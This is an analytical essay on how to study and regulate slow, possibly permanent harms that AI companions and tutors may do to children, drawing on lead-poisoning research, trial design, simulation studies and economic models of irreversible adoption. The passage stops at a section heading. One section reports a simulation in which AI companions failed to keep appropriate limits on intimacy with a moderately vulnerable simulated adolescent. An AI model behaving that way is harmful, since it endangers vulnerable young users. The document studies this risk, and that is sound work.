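Companies began selling leaded gasoline in 1923. Workers exposed to the additive at a New Jersey refinery soon developed convulsions, and five died. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that sales resumed after a brief pause. The harm to children was much harder to see. Doctors associated lead poisoning with visible symptoms, which typically start at about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* notes that American health officials still used that figure as their threshold for concern in the 1970s.

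In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in the teeth of children who had no symptoms. Children with more lead did worse on tests of intelligence and language and behaved worse at school. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, this was the first convincing evidence that relatively low levels of lead reduce IQ. It came 56 years after leaded gasoline went on sale.

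McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that lead lowered the IQ of Americans born between 1966 and 1970 by an average of 5.9 points. The figure is approximate because no national survey measured blood lead before 1976, so they had to infer earlier levels from gasoline sales. An effect of that size is nearly 0.4 standard deviations, and by the formula above, a study would need only about 100 children per group to detect it.

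The larger difficulty was finding a group of children without lead. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) report in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* that 99.8% of young American children in a survey from 1976 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which the World Health Organization now recommends intervention. Rose (1985) explains in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that when everyone is equally exposed to a cause, the usual comparisons between people reveal only who is most susceptible to it. Marmot gives an example in *Economic and social determinants of disease*: if everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, researchers there would never identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Similarly, if every 13-year-old had a companion, researchers might find that the shy ones had the fewest friends and conclude that shyness was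 the whole explanation.

Needleman's team could work around this problem because some children had absorbed much more lead than others, and the team could measure the difference in their teeth. Teenagers also vary in how many hours they use chatbots, but they choose those hours themselves, and lonely teenagers may choose more. Differences between heavy and light users could therefore come from loneliness rather than from the chatbot.

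By 1979 the children born between 1966 and 1970 were about 9 to 13 years old. McFarland and colleagues estimate that 99% of those born in the following decade also had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in early childhood, and that the share fell to 6% only for those born between 2001 and 2005. Even this decline was not due entirely to health research. Carmakers were introducing catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases and need unleaded fuel, and Chen, Gazze and colleagues say this contributed directly to the phase-out of leaded fuel.

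### When few non-users remain

If 60% of children use a product, a random sample of about 3,300 children would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between users and non-users. If 99% use it, the sample would have to be about 79,000, because only one child in a hundred would be a non-user. Those few non-users would also be unusual. Some would have very strict parents and others would have no phone, and either could affect their friendships.

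The product may also affect people who don't use it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a power grid. If engineers overload enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. An experimenter who compared the overloaded substations with the others would find no difference and might conclude that overloading was harmless. Similarly, a 14-year-old without an AI companion may lose company if her friends spend their evenings talking to theirs. If non-users suffer half as much harm as users, a study comparing the two groups will measure only half the harm to users, and will need four times as many people to detect it.

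Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend experiments on larger units, such as whole sections of a social network. For adolescents the natural unit is probably the school. Experimenting on whole schools reduces the spillover but requires more pupils, because pupils at the same school resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. If 2% of the variation in friendships lies between schools and each school supplies 100 pupils, the required sample rises from 1,570 to about 4,700 pupils per group, or 47 schools. Such an experiment is feasible before the product is widespread but much harder afterwards.

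Once everyone uses a product, researchers can still study its effects by asking some people to stop, but this method can miss effects that last. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of the language-learning app Duolingo. Long-time users who gave it up for a week would stay about as fluent as before, but it would be wrong to infer that the app had taught them nothing. This problem is most serious when harm is permanent. If an AI companion had permanently damaged its users' ability to make friends, those who stopped using it would be no better at making friends a month later, and a careless reader could take the null result as evidence of safety.

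### When the product changes first

The findings of a seven-year study describe the product as it was when the study began. A seven-year study that ended in December 2026 would have begun almost three years before ChatGPT's public release. One that enrolled users on the day of that release would end in late 2029.

In a *Science* article summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that this gap lets companies avoid responsibility. Products change daily or weekly, so research can be out of date before it is finished. Companies can then cite the lack of hard evidence as a reason not to regulate them, although they control much of the data and funding needed to produce it. Orben and Matias would require less evidence to start testing remedies, and less still where a company obstructs independent research.

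Researchers can also study features that remain from one version to the next. Bak-Coleman and colleagues favour experiments on particular design choices over measuring the effect of a whole platform. If a 2026 study found that memory of past conversations made teenagers more dependent on an AI companion, the finding would probably still matter in 2033, even though the underlying model would be quite different. This approach works less well for harms that several features cause together.

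### Early measurements in place of late ones

Researchers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome it is expected to predict. For the companion, they might count how many evenings a 13-year-old spends with friends instead of waiting to see what her friendships are like at 25.

A good predictor can fail as a surrogate, as blood lead did in a trial of the drug succimer. Blood lead is a good measure of exposure, and children with more of it tend to have lower IQs. Succimer removes lead from the blood. *The effect of chelation therapy with succimer on neuropsychological development in children* (2001) reports a trial in which Walter Rogan and colleagues gave succimer or a placebo to 780 exposed children aged one to two. Over the first six months, blood lead averaged 4.5 micrograms per decilitre lower in the treated group. After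 three years, the treated children's IQ was one point lower than the placebo group's, a difference well within chance, so lowering blood lead did not detectably repair the harm from earlier exposure. A smaller benefit remains possible, because the trial could only have detected a gain of just under three points or more, according to *Drug Treatment of Lead-Exposed Children Does Not Improve Psychological Test Scores* (2001), a statement from NIEHS, the American institute that led the trial.

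An early measurement can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit are often irritable and gain weight in the first two weeks, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a trial that short would make smoking look beneficial. Teenagers who lost a companion might also be miserable for two weeks, whatever the companion's long-term effect on them.

Early tests of the Romanian adoptees would have missed the emotional problems that emerged in adulthood. They would also have wrongly suggested that the adoptees' unusually high rate of low IQ scores would last.

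Researchers can't tell whether a surrogate, an early measure used in place of a later outcome, works until they have followed some people to that outcome. The first product of a new kind therefore has no proven surrogate. Researchers can reduce the risk of being misled by choosing a measure close to the outcome. Whether a teenager can make up with a friend after a quarrel is probably a better sign of later friendships than how happy she feels after a chat with the product. A bad early result may be enough reason to pause a release, because a mistaken pause can be ended, but a good one deserves less weight because the harm from a mistaken release may be permanent.

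### Following the first users closely

Studying early users closely lets researchers detect an effect with fewer children. If researchers measure friendships before the product arrives, and that measurement correlates at 0.7 with the later one, they can account for much of the ordinary variation between children. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations then requires 800 children per group instead of 1,570. Frequent interviews could also show whether isolation came before or after heavy use.

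Harm that appears at age 25 still takes 12 years to show in a 13-year-old user, and small groups are nearly useless for detecting rare harms. If an outcome affects 20 in 100,000 users, a group of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of including a case. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no cases among 1,000 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 7,200 cases in a year group of 2.4 million users. Early users may also be lonelier or more confident with technology than later ones.

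Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms from digital products. A registry could cover millions of users and might catch a rare and striking harm, much as the Boston hospital did with DES. It would be poor at catching a gradual loss of social confidence, because few teenagers would recognise it or think to report it.

### Simulated children

Researchers can also replace the children with language models. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) did this with six models acting as the companion. It defined 24 risks, six for each of four age groups from 3 to 29, and created three simulated users for each risk, with low, moderate and high psychological vulnerability. Pairing each user with each model gave 432 trials. Each trial ran for 30 simulated days with up to seven exchanges a day, for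 a total of 12,960 simulated days across all trials.

A language model plays the user. Numbers between 0 and 1 represent feelings such as loneliness, and at the end of each simulated day another model raises or lowers each number by at most 0.2. The new values shape what the user thinks and says the next day, and the companion receives memories of earlier conversations. A separate model, GPT-4.1, scores the companion's replies each day from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). When GPT-4.1 finds a bad reply, it looks for earlier replies that led to it and also takes a point off the scores for those days. Three experts rescored 100 episodes without seeing GPT-4.1's scores, and their agreement with the model was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

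Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that risk estimates become stable only after about 20 days, or 140 exchanges. Their main measure is the share of trials in which the running average of the daily scores is still at least as high as the day 1 score. This share is 100% on day 1 by definition and fell to about 47% by day 30. They find that risk is most delayed in adolescence, which they define as ages 14 to 18. The share averaged 51.3% over the month for adolescents and 54.5% to 56.1% for the other age groups.

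These results are weaker evidence of deterioration than they appear. If a companion's scores varied at random from day to day and never got worse, the first day would still be better than the long-run average in roughly half the trials, and the running average would fall below the first day's score. A fall to 47% is therefore close to what chance alone might produce. Shuffling the order of the days would show how much of the decline reflects real deterioration. The levelling-off after day 20 is also partly an artifact of the running average, which moves less with each day added, and it is weak evidence of what happens in the sixth month.

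The finding about adolescents has similar problems. Each age group had only 108 trials, so gaps of three to five points could easily be due to chance. The age groups also differed in more than age. One model played the adolescents and another played the children aged 7 to 13, and the adolescents talked to an emotional-support character while the younger children talked to a tutor.

All six companions were worse at keeping appropriate limits to intimacy with the moderately vulnerable adolescent than with either of the others. Age, actor and character were the same in this comparison. Shen and colleagues suggest that the companions recognise open distress but miss a user who gradually tests how secret or exclusive the relationship can become. This result is narrower but more useful to a developer, who could test for the fault before release and again with every new version, without exposing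 any children to it.

The simulation cannot show what such replies do to a person. The simulated adolescent has no friends at school to neglect, and a language model sets her level of loneliness. If the model's output doesn't match how real teenagers respond, a longer simulation will repeat the error. Shen and colleagues present the method as a way to probe products for risk, and their scores measure the companion's conduct, not a child's development. Those scores could become a surrogate endpoint only if researchers followed real users for years and found that the scores predicted how those users developed.

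## The value of waiting when harm is permanent

When evidence of harm takes years to appear, a company has to decide whether to release its product now or wait until researchers know more. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wild land worked out what waiting is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty should affect a decision to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

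### A road through a forest

Suppose a road through a forest would bring a benefit of 2 in the first period. In the second period it would bring 10 if people turn out to care little about the forest, or −6 if they care a great deal. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nobody can restore the forest once the road is built.

Building now yields 2 + (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −6) = 4. A planner who waits but learns nothing will build in the second period for an average benefit of 2, which is worse than building now. But a planner who finds out during the wait how much people value the forest will build only if the answer is favourable. That yields (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, which is better than building now.

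The gap between 5 and 2 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because better information may arrive before it must be made. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it in general form. If B(build) and B(keep) are the second-period benefits of the two choices, and E is the average over everything that might happen, then

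quasi-option value = E[max(B(build), B(keep))] − max(E[B(build)], E[B(keep)])

A planner who will learn the outcome before choosing can make the better choice in each case, so the expected value is the average of those better results. Without that information, the planner has to make the same choice in every case and can only pick the one with the better average result. The first average is never lower than the second, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it.

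Waiting is better than building the road by only 1 (5 − 4), although the quasi-option value is 3, because waiting gives up the first period's benefit. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning if one preserves, which is 3 here, from the net value of preserving, which is 1. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but his subtraction works only if waiting would have been the better choice even without learning.

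This value depends on uncertainty and an opportunity to learn as well as irreversibility, as the OECD points out. Fisher notes that postponing a decision gains nothing if the planner learns nothing in the meantime. The information must also be able to change the decision. If the road's worse outcome were 1 instead of −6, the planner would build in either case, so finding out in advance would have no value.

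Waiting also means giving up early benefits. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that an investor should go ahead only when the loss from deferring would exceed the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If the road brought 4 in the first period instead of 2, building now would yield 6 and waiting would still yield 5. The case for caution is less general when the choice is how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

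A forest will still be there next year, so a planner who waits keeps the same choice, but children grow older during the wait. Delaying a product therefore keeps the choice open only for younger cohorts. For the present cohort, the delay is a final decision against using the product at their current age.

### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. It models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools that adopt language models such as ChatGPT may be unable to remove them, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

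Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, given that none has happened so far. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Every quiet year is then mildly reassuring, and the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20%. The arrival rate λ is 0.05 per year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Three years without a disaster lower μ only to 17.7%, and twenty years lower it to 8.4%.

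A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − d)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, which improve at the rates g_O and g_N. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and d is the damage per unit of quality that it does there after a disaster. ρ is the discount rate, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is what the sector gains from adopting now. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

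As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where a disaster would do least damage. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because damage grows with the technology's power, and the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come. When damages are small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption, though it should still be gradual.

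The figures depend heavily on how the new technology compares with the old one at the start. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two are equally good at first, so adopting the new one brings no immediate gain. With the slower of their two growth rates, even the safest sectors would wait about 18 years under the condition. If the new technology were more than 25% better from the start, those sectors would adopt it immediately. A chatbot that already helps a child with homework is closer to that second case.

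Their belief equation suits sudden disasters better than slow harms. It assumes that bad news could arrive from the first day, so any period without it lowers the estimated chance of harm. A doctor who applied the equation to DES, starting with a 20% belief that it was harmful, would have lowered that to 13% after ten years without bad news, although the daughters' cancer seldom appeared that early. When a harm takes years to appear, the belief should hardly change until the first users reach the age at which it would show.

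One of their policy proposals obviously applies to children. A regulator could let sectors with low potential damage choose freely whether to adopt the technology, and keep the others out until it has proved relatively safe. If children's use counts as a high-damage sector, adults would go first. This works in the model because society learns as time passes, regardless of who uses the technology. In reality, even ten years of adult use would reveal very little about whether an AI companion affects how a 13-year-old learns to make friends.

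### The case for learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, partly for simplicity, that learning does not depend on adoption, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed it up. Gans (2024) makes that possibility the central issue in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls their assumption lab learning. His alternative is learning by use, which he calls "learning by doing".

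His model has two periods. A share x of the population adopts AI in the first period, and if AI is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability x. If no harm appears, the belief that AI is harmful falls from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

If the initial belief μ that AI is unsafe is 20% and half the population uses AI, a first period without harm lowers that belief to 11%. If everyone uses AI, a first period without harm proves that it is safe.

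Each period of full adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The second period counts for slightly less than the first, by a discount factor δ. When adoption is reversible, a planner who releases AI to everyone expects b − μd in the first period. In the second period the planner keeps it only if it has proved safe, which adds δ(1 − μ)b. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

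This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 1.9/4.9, or 38.8%. Without learning, the planner would release AI only if μ were below b/d, or 25%. Between 25% and 38.8%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn from the release.

The January 2024 draft gives the denominator as d − δb, which would put the limit at 61%. That cannot be right, because the payoff above is already negative at a 50% chance of harm (1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55). Correcting the error does not change the direction of the argument. Gans (2025), the published version, also concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption may be reversible.

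When adoption is irreversible, everyone who adopts in the first period must keep using AI in the second, even if it proves harmful. Releasing AI to everyone to learn whether it is harmful is then much less attractive. With the same numbers, full release is best in Gans's model only up to μ = 14.9%. Above that, the planner should release AI to part of the population, and above about 28.5% to nobody. At 25%, the best share is half. (The draft's formula for the best share does not follow from its payoff, so these figures are calculated directly from the payoff.) An optimistic planner therefore becomes more cautious, while a moderately pessimistic one, who would otherwise have refused AI altogether, tries it on a limited scale.

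Gans gives education as an example of a setting where harm is difficult to study in a lab. Generative AI may make assessment harder and so discourage students, but over a longer period it also gives them new, personalised ways to learn. A lab study would probably catch only the direct effect. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. If a government kept AI companions away from teenagers for five years and funded no research, it would know little more than when it started.

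If learning depends on use, everyone also has a reason to let others go first. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, show that this waiting slows learning for everyone. They find that the best response is to publish bad news at once and hold back good news for a while, so that people have less to gain by waiting. Holding back good news would be hard to defend to a parent deciding for a child, but publishing bad news at once is easy to accept.

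In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, and changes that make adoption easier to reverse. He does not conclude that companies should release everything quickly. He gives social media's possible effects on children's mental health as an example of an unintended consequence with no simple regulatory remedy, because the platforms are everywhere.

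### A product that can be withdrawn and a harm that cannot

In both models, adoption may be irreversible. The following example changes Gans's model so that the injury is irreversible instead. Its numbers are illustrative.

There are two cohorts, and the second reaches the age of use after the first has passed it. The product gives each cohort a benefit of 1. With probability μ, it also does a lasting harm, D, to every cohort that uses it. D is 7.6, which could represent a loss of 4 during the years of use and another 4 in the next period, discounted by a factor of 0.9 (4 + 0.9 × 4). The second cohort's results are also discounted by a factor of 0.9. The company can withdraw the product at any time, but withdrawal does not reduce any harm to children who have already used it.

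Suppose the company releases the product to the whole first cohort and researchers establish any harm before the second cohort starts. The first cohort expects 1 − 7.6μ. The second gets the product only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9(1 − μ). Together that makes

1 − 7.6μ + 0.9(1 − μ) = 1.9 − 8.5μ

Full release is therefore worthwhile up to μ = 1.9/8.5, or 22.4%. If withdrawal also ended the harm to existing users, the loss would be 4 instead of 7.6, and the limit would be Gans's 38.8%. A company that relies on being able to withdraw the product, but overlooks the lasting harm, would accept far too much risk.

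If researchers do not establish the harm in time, both cohorts use the product and the total is

(1 + 0.9)(1 − 7.6μ) = 1.9 − 14.44μ

The limit then falls to 1/7.6, or 13.2%. This is the same limit as for a company that never plans to gather evidence, because evidence that arrives after the last affected cohort has no effect on the decision.

Now suppose the company starts with a pilot on 1% of the first cohort. If the product is harmful, the pilot has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, in which case the company never releases the product. If the pilot finds no harm, the whole second cohort gets the product, but the rest of the first cohort never does.

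The pilot itself is worth 0.01(1 − 7.6μ). If the product is safe, which has probability 1 − μ, the second cohort gains 1. If it is harmful and the pilot misses it, which has probability 0.2μ, the second cohort gets 1 − 7.6 = −6.6. The total is

0.01(1 − 7.6μ) + 0.9[(1 − μ) − 0.2μ × 6.6] = 0.91 − 2.164μ

This value, 0.91 − 2.164μ, is positive when μ is below 0.91/2.164, or 42%. It exceeds the value of a promptly corrected full release, 1.9 − 8.5μ, when μ is above 0.99/6.336, or 15.6%.

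| Chance that the product is harmful | Full release, harm found too late | Full release, harm found in time | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 30% | −2.43 | −0.65 | 0.26 |

At a 5% risk, the pilot is the worst choice because it keeps 99% of the first cohort from a product that is very probably good for them. At 10%, the best choice depends on how quickly a full release would reveal the harm. If the harm would come to light too late, the pilot is better than a full release once μ is above 8.1%. At 20%, the pilot is best whether the harm would come to light in time or too late.

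The comparison with the late finding somewhat overstates the pilot's advantage. A harm that takes too long to show in a full release will usually take too long to show in a pilot that started on the same day. Following the pilot's users closely may shorten the wait, but not for a harm that appears only at age 25.

### Where the pilot's advantage comes from

In Gans's model, the chance of finding harm is proportional to the number of users, so a pilot on 1% of users would be nearly useless. It would detect harm 1% of the time and be worthwhile only up to μ = 13.3%, barely above the limit for releasing the product blindly. For this reason, the best choice in his reversible case is always to release AI to everyone or to nobody.

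Researchers learn a great deal about common harms from the first few thousand users and little from the next million, so proportional learning describes this process poorly. If 2.4 million children in a year group would use the product, a 1% pilot would have 24,000 participants, many more than a study needs to detect a small average loss. An 80% chance of detection is therefore a conservative estimate for a common harm that appears in time. That estimate is far too optimistic for a rare harm, which can take ten times as many users to detect. Gans is closer to the truth in that case, and only wide use is likely to reveal the problem.

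Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this. In their model, the chance of learning from a test on n users is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to settle the question and α is below 1. If κ were 10% of the cohort and α were 0.1, a test on 1% of the cohort would have a 79% chance of learning the answer, nearly the same as in the pilot above.

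Their model is less suited to slow harms. They assume that the short-run effect of AI equals its long-run effect plus a random error that averages zero, so an early test is as likely to overstate the harm as to understate it. With children, early results can be biased in one direction, as they were for the Romanian adoptees' emotional problems, and testing more children would not correct that.

Suppose a full release and a pilot each had an 80% chance of detecting harm. The pilot would then be better once μ passed 1/7.6, or about 13.2%. Because both would provide the same information, giving the product to the other 99% of the first cohort would be justified only if those users could expect to benefit from it. Only the additional information from a full release can justify accepting a higher risk.

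If lab learning could detect the harm just as reliably, it would be better still at any risk above 13.2%, because no child would have to use the product first. At a 20% risk, waiting for such research would be worth 0.48. Without the research, the company's best choice would be never to release the product, which is worth 0, so the whole 0.48 is quasi-option value. But simulations and animal experiments are unlikely to detect harm to human friendships that reliably. If they detected it 30% of the time, waiting for them would be worthwhile only up to a risk of 17.8%.

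### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one part of the example and keeps the rest. In the last two rows, new cohorts arrive indefinitely. If a pilot misses a harm in these rows, researchers find it after the same number of cohorts have used the product in full release.

| Assumption | Full release is worthwhile up to | Pilot is better above | Pilot is worthwhile up to |
|---|---|---|---|
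| Original example, harm found before the second cohort | 22.4% | 15.6% | 42% |
| Benefit twice as large | 40.4% | 30.4% | 63% |
| Harm twice as large | 11.8% | 7.9% | 25% |
| Pilot includes 10% of the first cohort | 22.4% | 15.9% | 35% |
| Pilot detects harm 50% of the time | 22.4% | 21.7% | 23% |
| Pilot detects harm 95% of the time | 22.4% | 13.7% | 71% |
| Pilot wrongly condemns a safe product 10% of the time | 22.4% | 16.8% | 40% |
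| Endless cohorts, harm found after one | 60.2% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Endless cohorts, harm found after seven | 22.5% | 14.4% | 59% |

The size of the harm relative to the benefit matters most. Doubling the benefit roughly doubles the risk at which a pilot becomes the better choice. Anyone who thinks that a product does children a great deal of good, or that going without it causes them a permanent loss, should count that as part of the benefit and will then accept more risk.

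The pilot's detection rate matters almost as much. A pilot that detects half of all harms is the best option only in a very narrow range, and one that detects less than about 48% is never the best option. Such a pilot can be worse than no pilot if people treat finding no harm as proof of safety. Suppose the risk is 30% and a pilot that detects half of all harms finds none. The remaining risk is about 18% (0.15/0.85), which is still above the 13.2% threshold beyond which the second cohort would expect to lose.

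Adding more cohorts changes how much risk is worth taking, but it barely changes the choice between a pilot and a full release. In both of the last two rows, a pilot becomes better at a risk of about 14% to 16%, whether the finding takes one cohort or seven. This is because the main difference between the two policies is always the children who use the product before researchers know whether it causes harm. On average, these children gain if the risk is below 13.2% and lose if it is above. The risk at which a pilot becomes better is slightly higher than 13.2% only because a pilot can miss a harm that a full release would have revealed.

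### Who gains, who loses and who decides

With endless cohorts, a full release that is corrected promptly appears worthwhile even at a 60% risk of permanent harm, because the model adds together gains and losses that fall on different children. In the original example, at a 20% risk, the expected value is −0.52 for the first cohort and 0.72 for the second. The sum is positive, so the model favors release, although the first cohort would be better off without it.

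Economists routinely add up gains and losses in this way, which is often reasonable for a planner deciding about roads. It is much harder to justify when the losses fall on 13-year-olds and the gains go to younger children. A company that refused to expose any cohort to an expected loss for the sake of later ones would stop at 13.2%, however much it might learn. The same objection applies to a pilot above that level, though the pilot would expose only a hundredth as many children. One answer is to make the pilot safer than ordinary use, with closer supervision and early help, so that participants face a smaller D than everyone else would.

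The company may also count only the harm it bears itself. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that firms adopt a technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the company in the example receives the whole benefit but bears a quarter of the harm, because most of the loss falls on former users who never connect it with the product. Its own D is then 1.9, so it will favour a promptly corrected full release up to a risk of 68%, and will prefer a pilot to a full release only above 58%. When everyone's benefits and harms are counted, those thresholds are 22.4% and 15.6%.

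A court could make the company pay more of the cost later. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability works better than restrictions in advance in many situations. But liability is unusually weak for slow developmental harm, because a former user would have to show, perhaps ten years later, that the product caused her difficulty. Even if she succeeded, the money could pay for treatment but could not reverse permanent harm to her development.

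Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether a product may go straight to the public or must go through a limited test. After the test, it decides whether to allow a wider release or order a withdrawal. They favour this over a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than regulators, and a regulator cannot see what a developer believes. If the developer in the example puts the risk at 10% and the regulator puts it at 20%, they will disagree about the pilot even if they agree on everything else. The two-stage rule lets the regulator require the test based on its own estimate, without knowing the developer's. But the regulator still needs an estimate, and there may be very little evidence to base one on when a product is the first of its kind.

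## Precaution under unknown odds and the harm of keeping children out

A regulator with no evidence about a new product can still write down a probability of harm, but may be unable to defend it. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished this situation from ordinary risk. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) defines Knightian uncertainty as knowing which outcomes are possible without being able to assign probabilities to them. Many real cases are less extreme. A regulator may know only that the chance of harm is between 1% and 40%, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty.

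Consider an AI tutor for 12-year-olds that explains mathematics, sets exercises and answers questions at any hour. It might help children who have fallen behind catch up, but it might also leave them unable to work through a hard problem on their own, and that weakness might last. Nobody knows how likely the lasting harm is, because only adults have used the tutor so far.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

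Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a 12-year-old girl is behind in mathematics and has no other help. The table shows scores for her education on an illustrative scale, where 0 is an ordinary result.

| Choice | If the tutor is safe | If it does lasting harm | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 | −8 | −8 | 4 |
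| Withhold | −4 | −4 | −4 | 6 |

Without the tutor she never catches up, so withholding it scores −4 whatever the tutor would have done. Withholding it is therefore the maximin choice, because −4 is better than −8, the worst score from providing it.

A rival rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Releasing a harmful tutor would leave her 4 points worse off than withholding it, while withholding a safe one would leave her 6 points worse off than releasing it, so the rule favors release. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a dispute over which rule better expresses precaution. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to lost benefits, while Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

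Treating the outcomes as equally likely doesn't settle whether to release the tutor, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. With two outcomes, release averages −3, which is better than the −4 for withholding. But if the lasting harm is split into two kinds, dependence on the tutor and a lost interest in mathematics, and all three outcomes are treated as equally likely, release averages −4.7 and withholding is better, though nothing about the tutor has changed. Sunstein considers the assumption of equal odds essentially arbitrary.

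Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for infinitely risk-averse people. Sunstein replies that this objection relies on probabilities, which are unavailable under pure uncertainty. Even so, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. A society that paid to remove every possible catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to spend on a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. Similarly, a school that banned everything that could conceivably cause lasting harm would have few teaching materials left.

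The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only when the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. The girl's case fails the condition about gains, because catching up in mathematics matters a great deal to her. A classmate who is doing well and has a good teacher comes much closer to meeting it.

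Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution requires giving up almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many rules recommend it, so the case offers little guidance for harder ones.

A regulator who can put limits on the chance of lasting harm may not need any of these rules. With the numbers in the table, releasing the tutor is better on average whenever that chance is below 60%. A regulator who can defend "somewhere below 40%" can therefore decide without choosing an exact figure. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis but notes that it fails when the range is too wide. A regulator who could say only "between 20% and 80%" could not decide this way, because that range includes values on both sides of 60%.

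### Paying to keep a choice open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes two more specific principles. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. This principle applies the reasoning behind quasi-option value to regulation. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic.

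Withholding the tutor from children keeps open the option to decide later, but this year's 12-year-olds go without its help. Under the irreversibility principle, some loss of this kind is worth accepting, but calculating how much would require the missing probabilities. Waiting is also irreversible for these children, because they keep growing up in the meantime.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) separates this loss of flexibility from a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something distinctive that other goods do not replace. Sunstein's main example is the extinction of a species. A lasting loss of the ability to reason independently seems similar, since money would not make up for it. But never having learned enough mathematics to follow an argument that uses numbers is a comparable loss. Sunstein says this second meaning recommends no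 particular policy, only a certain way of thinking about such losses.

The catastrophe principle is a clearer guide to scale. A lasting difficulty in one child would be serious for her but not a catastrophe for society, though it might become one if a whole cohort had it. The principle is therefore a strong reason not to give the tutor to every 12-year-old at once, but a weak reason to keep it from the first few thousand.

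### Proportion and consistency

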